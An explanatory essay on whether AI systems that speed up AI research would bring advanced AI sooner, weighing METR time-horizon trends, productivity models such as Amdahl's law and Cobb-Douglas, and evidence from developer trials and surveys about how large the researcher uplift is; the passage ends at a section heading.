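# Would AI that speeds up AI research bring advanced AI sooner, and how uncertain is the speedup?

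## Why would faster AI research change a forecast?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do much of the programming and a growing share of the rest. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and think AI is on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years. If AI's help speeds up research, AI will improve faster than it did before, and a forecast that assumes the old pace will put advanced AI too late. How much too late depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well.

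A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It can be a single date or a probability distribution over dates. The stated level matters as much as the date, because two forecasters who say 2028 and 2031 may agree entirely if they mean different milestones. For example, the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, on how forecasters revised their views in late 2026, distinguishes a superintelligence that can fully automate AI R&D from one that can do every digital task.

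### How a benchmark becomes a date

Many timelines start from *benchmark extrapolation*, which means extending the past trend of AI scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. But a single benchmark rarely provides a long trend to extend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon score near the maximum, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

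METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets round this by using human working time as a common scale for tasks of very different difficulty. The *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced, is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

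P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t the human time for the task, β the steepness of the curve and h the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone, and it doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

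In the original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time stayed at 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward.

To turn such a trend into a date, a forecaster picks a target, such as a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours), and calculates when the trend will reach it. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 31 times as long, or about five doublings. The month-long horizon arrives in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. These doubling times differ only because the forecaster starts the trend at different points, and that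 choice moves the date by 17 months.

Errors in the human times affect the trend's doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at a 131-day doubling time.

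A worse problem is that METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise in time horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at judgement than at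 coding.

The other widely used measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for general capability. The units have no everyday meaning, but GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, based on data from 1 September 2026. The rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year. If the newer trend continues, the best score would reach 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

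The ECI and METR's time horizon show roughly the same pace of progress. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success corresponds to about five ECI points. A gain of fourteen ECI points a year would then mean a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. This agreement is only modestly reassuring. Epoch AI notes that the metrics on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and METR chose most of its original tasks because they could be checked the same way.

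Both kinds of extrapolation also assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. Epoch AI's line for the older models, extended to June 2026, gives a best score of about 144. The actual best score was 162, which the line would not have reached for about another three years. A new kind of model is enough to explain that break, even if AI did not help with the research. But the break shows that a prediction interval around a trend, which describes how models scatter about the line, does not allow for a later change in slope.

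### What progress is made of

AI progress has four main inputs. *Labour* is the work of researchers and engineers. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test ideas. *Training compute* is the computing power used for the final training of a released model. *Data* are the text, worked examples and practice problems from which the model learns. Labour and experiment compute together produce better methods, which raise *algorithmic efficiency*, so that a given capability needs less training compute. A developer then applies the methods at full scale, using training compute and data.

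AI most directly adds to the labour available for research. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, can do an engineer's work and produce some kinds of training data, but it cannot quickly build a data centre. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

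All four inputs grew during the years the benchmark trends cover, and the trends reflect their combined effect. If another input stops growing, the trend could therefore be flat or even falling despite faster research. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have largely found a substitute by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. They may find substitutes in other areas too, but if they don't, some of the gain from faster research will go toward making up for the shortage of data.

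### From a faster task to an earlier date

Between an engineer who finishes early and an earlier date for advanced AI there are four different speedups:

task speedup → researcher uplift → research speedup → capability speedup → date

*Task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a four-hour job takes one hour with AI, the task speedup is 4.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output. It is usually smaller than the speedup on individual tasks, because researchers also do work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes tasks that used to fill half the week four times faster, a researcher can finish a week's work in five eighths of a week, for an uplift of 1.6. Time spent checking the AI's work may reduce that. But uplift can be higher than the time savings alone would give if an engineer runs several agents at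 once, or uses them for analyses that were never worth a day of human time.

*Research speedup* is the factor by which AI help raises the rate of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help. Other inputs, such as chips, can limit it. A team that writes experiments twice as fast but has the same number of chips may wait longer to run them, and extra researchers, human or artificial, sometimes duplicate each other's work. But if AI helps a team choose more informative experiments or run them with less computation, the same chips yield more progress.

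*Capability speedup* is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. If half of the usual growth in capability comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress makes capabilities improve only 1.5 times as fast. But capability speedup can also be larger than the research speedup, because it includes the effects of bigger budgets, more staff and new training methods. The ECI's change from 6 points a year to 14 is a capability speedup of more than 2, whether or not coding agents contributed to it.

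The size of a capability speedup also depends on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a model moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent burst of progress may therefore only mean that models have reached a part of the scale where gains are easier.

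The date of a milestone depends on how much progress remains and whether the speedup lasts. If the pace of progress doubles, a distant milestone arrives years earlier and a near one months earlier.

People confuse these quantities because they describe each of them as "AI makes us so many times faster". In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which examined the company's internal data that autumn, estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives both figures, along with METR's view that the poll answers were very weak evidence and that a faster individual does not make an equally faster company. Both figures could be right, since they belong to different links of the chain,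 but a forecaster who used 12 instead of 1.9 would get a date that is far too early.

Shares and success rates can also be mistaken for speedups. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, on how the maker of ChatGPT uses AI in its own research, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. That is a large change in what agents can do, but it doesn't mean that research doubled in speed or sped up by any particular amount, because the tasks that still fail may be the ones that hold a project up. Likewise, if AI writes 80% of a company's code, coding is not necessarily five times faster, because engineers still review the code and would not have written some of it themselves.

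### The basic argument

With the terms in place, the argument for earlier dates is short:

1. A benchmark trend describes how fast AI improved while human researchers did most of the work.
2. AI now does part of the work, and its share is rising.
3. With this help, research goes faster than it otherwise would.
4. Therefore AI will improve faster than the trend, and the date that the trend implies is too late.

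Faster AI research would not necessarily bring advanced AI sooner than current trends suggest. A trend fitted to 2024–2026 already includes whatever AI contributed in those years, so extending it assumes some AI help. For progress to beat that trend, AI's contribution has to grow. The other inputs also have to keep growing about as fast as they did, or faster research may only keep progress on the trend. Both assumptions are reasonable for the next year or two, but neither is guaranteed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats three paths to 2030 as plausible, namely a slowdown, progress at current rates, and a dramatic acceleration, which could happen if, for example, AI speeds up AI research.

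In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In his account, the decisive moment comes when a machine overtakes people. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead describes a gradual process in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research tasks, and progress speeds up well before AI can do everything. Davidson's version is the one that bears on timelines today, because a forecast that assumes research will continue at its old speed would be wrong even if research ran steadily at one and a half times that speed, without an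 explosion or progress that feeds on itself.

The usual objection is that labour is not the only constraint on AI research. Chan and colleagues, who think a radical acceleration is possible, list several others: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, models need data, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however skilled its designers are. But they also argue that labour must matter a great deal, because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had only a tenth of their researchers. This doesn't show that adding researchers would speed up progress by a similar amount. A restaurant would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine in ten of its cooks, but hiring ten times as many would help little if it had only one stove. How tightly the other constraints limit AI research is an empirical question.

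Others accept that AI speeds up research but doubt that anyone knows by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said of the METR study that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR saw figures on training and computing power, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, and still put the true capability speedup anywhere between a factor of 1.3 and 3. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves. Four years of progress at the former pace would take about three years at the low end of the range and sixteen months at the high end.

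## How much more research does freed time buy?

Researcher uplift depends on how much of the job AI speeds up and on what researchers do with the hours it frees. If coding becomes ten times faster, a researcher can write the same programs and spend the spare time on planning and analysis, or write far more programs. In the example below, the standard formulas for these choices give estimates that differ by a factor of three for the same AI tool.

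### When the mix of work stays fixed

Suppose that every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, reading and interpreting results. Count the time a project took before AI as 1, and let s be the share of it that went to coding. If AI makes coding g times faster, the coding now takes s/g, while the other work still takes 1 − s. The whole project takes (1 − s) + s/g, so the number of projects a researcher finishes in a year rises by the factor

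U = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

where U is the researcher uplift. This is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that if part of a program has to run on a single processor, that part limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole.

If coding is half the job and becomes 10 times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old time, and the uplift is 1.82. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the uplift is 1.98. The uplift can never exceed 2, because the other half of the job still takes as long as before.

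After the tenfold speedup, coding takes only an eleventh of the researcher's time, so better coding tools would save little more time. Doubling the speed of the other work would help much more, raising the uplift from 1.82 to 3.33. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort in its own research.

A real research job has many parts, and AI helps with some more than others. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the software that serves models to users. The AI researcher Leo Gao expects AI to make some kinds of research work 100 times faster and a lot of others twice as fast, and to be useless for much of the rest. If, for illustration, these three kinds of work made up a tenth, a half and two fifths of the job, it would take 0.001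 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.651 of its old time, for an uplift of 1.54. Without the hundredfold speedup, the uplift would still be 1.33.

Amdahl's law can overestimate the speedup, because it assumes faster coding doesn't slow anything else down. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed work records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the amount of code rose by an average of 30% after companies adopted coding agents. But the average time between submitting a change and merging it into the shared code grew by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. There was no statistically significant change in how quickly teams completed tasks and larger features.

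These were ordinary software companies, and the result doesn't exclude a small gain. But AI companies have met the same obstacle. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

### When researchers do more of what has become cheap

Amdahl's law doesn't account for researchers choosing how much of each task to do. If reading the literature takes a tenth of a project, that is because researchers stop when another hour of reading looks less useful than an hour of something else. Once AI makes reading much faster, it is worth reading more thoroughly than before. Gao concludes that the true gain is somewhat larger than Amdahl's law implies. For a task that fills a tenth of the job and becomes 100 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of only 1.11, and the extra reading would add to that.

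How much it adds depends on how quickly extra reading, or extra code, loses its value. Economists represent this with a production function, which is a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = C^s × N^(1−s)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and s is again the share of time that went to coding before AI. Each extra unit of code adds less to research output than the last, but it always adds something.

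Under this function, a researcher who wants as much output as possible keeps spending the same share of time on coding, however cheap it becomes. Cheaper code is a reason to write more of it, and the falling value of extra code is a reason to move on to other work, and the two exactly balance. In the earlier example the researcher still codes for half the week, produces ten times as much code and does the same amount of other work as before. The uplift is

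U = g^s = 10^0.5 = 3.16

The same tool gives an uplift of 1.82 if the mix of work is fixed and 3.16 under Cobb-Douglas. With a fixed mix, the researcher puts most of the saved time into other work and ends up with 1.82 times as much of everything. Writing ten times as much code would be pointless, because nobody would have time to plan the experiments it was for or study the results. Under Cobb-Douglas, the extra code is useful by itself. For example, a researcher might test many more variants of an idea without having any more ideas. Cobb-Douglas also puts no ceiling on the uplift, which would reach 10 if coding became a hundred times faster.

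Both formulas are special cases of a more general one, the constant-elasticity function. Its extra ingredient is the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which says how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. The uplift, if researchers divide their time in the best way, is

U = (s × g^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

The formula gives Amdahl's law when σ is 0 and approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. When σ is above 1, code can largely replace other work, and researchers shift their time towards coding. The table applies the formula to the same example, where coding is half the job and the task speedup is 10 in every row.

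| Elasticity σ | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Rise in code output | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 9% | 1.8-fold | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8-fold | 2.31 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 10-fold | 3.16 |
| 2 | 91% | 18-fold | 5.50 |

Gao expects a gain a bit above Amdahl's figure, which would put σ above 0 but probably well below 1. That expectation is an informed guess about how research works, and we can't use the formula to test it.

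The third column matters for interpreting company statistics. Code output depends on both how fast people code and how many hours they spend coding, so a tool that makes coding ten times faster may lead to anywhere from two to eighteen times as much code. A rise in code output therefore measures neither task speedup nor researcher uplift, which is smaller than the rise in code in every row but the first.

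### What an eightfold rise in code implies

The best-known statistic of this kind is that the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The opening of Anthropic's article instead gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

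In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what researcher uplift the figure implies. His calculation reverses the example above by inferring the task speedup from the amount of code. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. Under Cobb-Douglas, time spent on coding doesn't change, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times faster, and the uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83.

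One might expect the answer to depend heavily on σ, as it does in the table. It hardly does. If M is the factor by which code output rises, the model implies

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M fixed at 8, the uplift is 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at an elasticity of 2. These are close because the two unknowns, the elasticity and the coding speedup, offset each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding became about 23 times faster. They would then spend only 17% of their time on coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. At an elasticity of 2, extra code is very useful, so coding needs to be only 4.8 times faster to explain the same volume, and researchers spend 83% of their time on it.

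This is partly luck. For small changes in σ around 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ s(1 − s) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2) × (σ − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when M equals e², or about 7.39, and 8 is close to that. At a very different level of code output, σ would matter more.

The eightfold rise also seems to rule out the fixed mix of work that Amdahl's law assumes. If coding was half the job and extra code is useless without a matching increase in other work, even infinitely fast coding can only double the amount of code worth writing. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would require a task speedup above 23x and researchers who spend less than 17% of their time coding.

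But this inference works only if researchers write code because it advances research. Someone who believes code and planning can't replace each other that easily could accept the eightfold rise and conclude that much of the new code contributes little. The model can't show which reading is right, because it assumes that people divide their time optimally.

In a second version of the model, Kwa drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. This version divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time evenly between the two before AI, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49. As the low-stakes share rises from 30% to 90%, the uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33. These figures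 are lower than the first version's 2.83 because most of the added lines are low-stakes code, which is less valuable.

### Why the new code may be worth less

All of these results treat a new line of code as equal to an old line of the same kind. There are several reasons to doubt that.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

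However, wordier code can't easily explain the whole rise. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Unless newer models are much wordier than their predecessors, most of that later growth is added functionality. Kwa has the impression that they are not, but adds that code could become even wordier if researchers no longer have time to read it.

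The additional functionality may not be worth much either. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo an entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done these by hand. Similarly, in April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is an enormous task speedup, but Anthropic had evidently not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so their value to the company was probably well below that.

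Time savings are misleading for the same reason. In an analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) warns that people who do their AI-assisted tasks ten times faster probably don't create ten times as much value. They take on less valuable tasks because AI makes them easy, and the transcripts leave out work done without AI. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR therefore asked how much more value people create with AI, and distinguished this from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it.

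People may also write more code than is useful because it has become fun, or because their organisation encourages it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, but that removes only one possible motive. Some of the new code has nothing to do with research. Anthropic also sells software, and the 800 fixes improved a service for customers, which can be an excellent use of an engineer's time without bringing the next model closer.

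Even modest corrections of these kinds can change the conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.63.

Another correction raises the estimate, because AI helps with more than code. If AI made all other work just 1.3 times faster, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. That assumption is plausible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that, between August and October 2026, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, compared with 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Those rates make it unlikely that AI speeds up only coding.

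Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and notes that others at METR disagree. There is a good case for substantial uplift, but the case for a figure above 2 is weaker because it depends on the value of the new code, which line counts barely measure. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because the pace of progress also depends on computing power.

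### How researchers spend their time

The models also require an estimate of the share of the job that coding used to take up. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median answer when people were asked for a reasonable figure. The result is far more sensitive to this share than to σ. Under Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 2 if coding was a third of the job and 4 if it was two thirds.

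In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers, whose answers give some idea of how they worked before coding agents were common. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes research as a loop in which researchers form a hypothesis, design an experiment and write its code, run it, analyse the results, and start again. They also read other people's work and communicate with colleagues. Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but these seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming.

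That pattern suggests a large role for coding, but the interviews don't provide a percentage. One participant thought that an AI that could run a well-defined experiment (replacing one component of a model and testing the result) would automate 60% of their time. Another said the same ability would save hours or days in a project of several months. The longer account, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), explains that planning time is hard to specify because planning overlaps with designing experiments and reading. Senior researchers also spent less time on engineering and more on managing people, so a single percentage can't describe a whole company. Only three of the eight participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI laboratories.

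The formulas treat planning and coding as separate inputs, which is a problem because the two overlap. One of Owen's participants said that when the work is new, a researcher discovers which decisions it involves by writing the code, and remembering those decisions helps when something goes wrong later. A researcher who hands that work to an agent may have to spend some of the saved time understanding what the agent did.

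The categories have since become much finer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, modelled on O*NET, a database of the work done in about 1,000 American occupations. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the list doesn't include how many hours researchers spend on each task. Without those hours, even perfect ratings couldn't be turned into an uplift, because automating ten one-minute tasks saves less time than automating one that takes a day.

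OpenAI has applied the list to its own agents by classifying the text they produce. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. The agents' output is weak evidence of how people spend their time. An agent can produce a lot of text on a task that used to take a researcher ten minutes, and planning might take people many hours but barely appear in the agents' output.

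OpenAI has also tracked its researchers' work by subject. Documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of hiring. But the breakdown doesn't show how researchers divide their time among planning, coding and analysis.

The share of time that went to coding before AI therefore remains a guess, as does the share of that coding that was low-stakes, which Kwa's second model depends on. It is also unclear how much of the working week researchers now spend checking AI output. Under Amdahl's law, that time would count as part of the work that hasn't become faster.

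Time records from inside an AI company would narrow the range considerably. Kwa points out that the share of time researchers now spend on coding would also help to estimate σ. If that share is about the same as before AI, σ is close to 1. If it has fallen from a half to a sixth while code output has risen eightfold, σ is closer to 0.5.

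## How much more productive does AI make researchers?

No AI company has published time records of that kind, so estimates of researcher uplift rely on weaker evidence. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that randomly decide whether a programmer may use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known one, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real jobs from their own open-source projects, such as bug fixes and new features. They predicted how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. The jobs took two hours on average. When allowed AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or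 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a task speedup of 0.84. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Earlier studies mostly found gains, but they used artificial tasks or counted output. In laboratory experiments, programmers with AI tools finished their tasks 21% or 56% faster. One task was to write a very basic web server, and a model's training data probably contains many examples. Field studies found 14% to 51% more output, measured as lines of code or the number of changes submitted, but AI can raise both without developers getting more done. METR's developers wrote down each task before the coin toss, so wordier code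 or smaller submissions couldn't produce an apparent gain.

The main weakness of the trial is its narrow setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held new code to high standards. An assistant helps less when a developer already knows the code well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They also warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. These limitations don't account for the 39-point gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result, and that gap is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speedup.

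A simple sum shows how a capable tool can cost time. Suppose a developer hands every task to an agent, which succeeds at a share p of them. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes a fraction c of the time the task would have taken by hand, and the developer redoes the failures from scratch. The average time, relative to working without AI, is

c + (1 − p)

so AI saves time only if p is larger than c. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and takes 40% of the usual time to supervise makes work 10% slower. It can still feel like a help, because the successes are memorable and the supervision is spread thinly over the day.

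### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents were coming into wide use. It had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the earlier trial. METR (2026) found that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%). These are task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

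METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they are probably too low. The trial asked developers to do half of their tasks without AI, and more and more of them refused to take part. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI. Among the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

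Such choices can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, with AI saving 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. With AI, all ten take 14.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

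The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

Estimates of how much higher the true figure is depend on assumptions about the missing tasks and people. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, filled in the missing data with values deliberately chosen to favour large effects and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author doesn't offer that as a best guess, but it suggests that correcting for ordinary selection would not raise METR's estimate to a doubling of speed. However, the method extrapolates from the largest effects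 in the data, which are a poor guide if the missing tasks are mostly like the 20-hour job.

METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make recruitment even harder. As agents improve, the people and tasks that matter most for AI R&D will be the hardest to include in a trial.

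### Asking people what they gain

Surveys avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give anything up. But the question "how much more productive are you with AI?" is ambiguous. METR (2026) distinguishes three meanings. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster people could now do the work they did before AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer their present work would take without AI. *Uplift in value* compares the value of what they produce with and without AI, allowing for changes in what they work on. Uplift in value is the closest to researcher uplift.

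The three measures of uplift can differ widely for the same person. The researcher in the earlier example gets a tool that makes coding ten times faster and still spends half the week coding, which is the optimal split under the Cobb-Douglas function. The old week's work now takes 0.55 of a week, so uplift on old tasks is 1.82. The new week's work includes ten times as much code and would have taken 5.5 weeks without the tool, five for the code and half a week for everything else, so uplift on new tasks is 5.5. Uplift in value is 3.16.

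Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive an inequality between the three measures from a simple model of how people divide their time. In the model, people shift their time towards tasks that AI has sped up. The old-task measure misses the benefit of that shift, while the new-task measure exaggerates it by counting the time the new work would have taken by hand, which is more than anyone was willing to spend. Cunningham and Whitfill call work "Cadillac tasks" when the new-task figure greatly exceeds the gain in value.

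From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was that AI made respondents 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI their team would need to replace them, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one of these value questions, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

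One would expect this kind of gap if people spend part of their time on Cadillac tasks. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't speed up any of the week's other work, the academic could truthfully report a speedup of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. METR was surprised that the difference between the speed and value answers wasn't larger.

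The survey's main weakness is that it did not measure respondents' actual productivity. METR found the respondents mostly through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may favour people with strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been, but that knowledge may equally have made their estimates too low.

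The 2025 trial offers a crude way to discount the answers. The developers in it believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so their estimate was about 1.5 times too high. If METR's respondents overestimate by the same factor, a value uplift of 1.4 to 2 shrinks to between 0.9 and 1.3. I doubt the error has stayed the same, since people have had another year to learn what the tools are good for, but no later study has compared believed and measured speedups in the same group.

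### The fourfold figure from Anthropic

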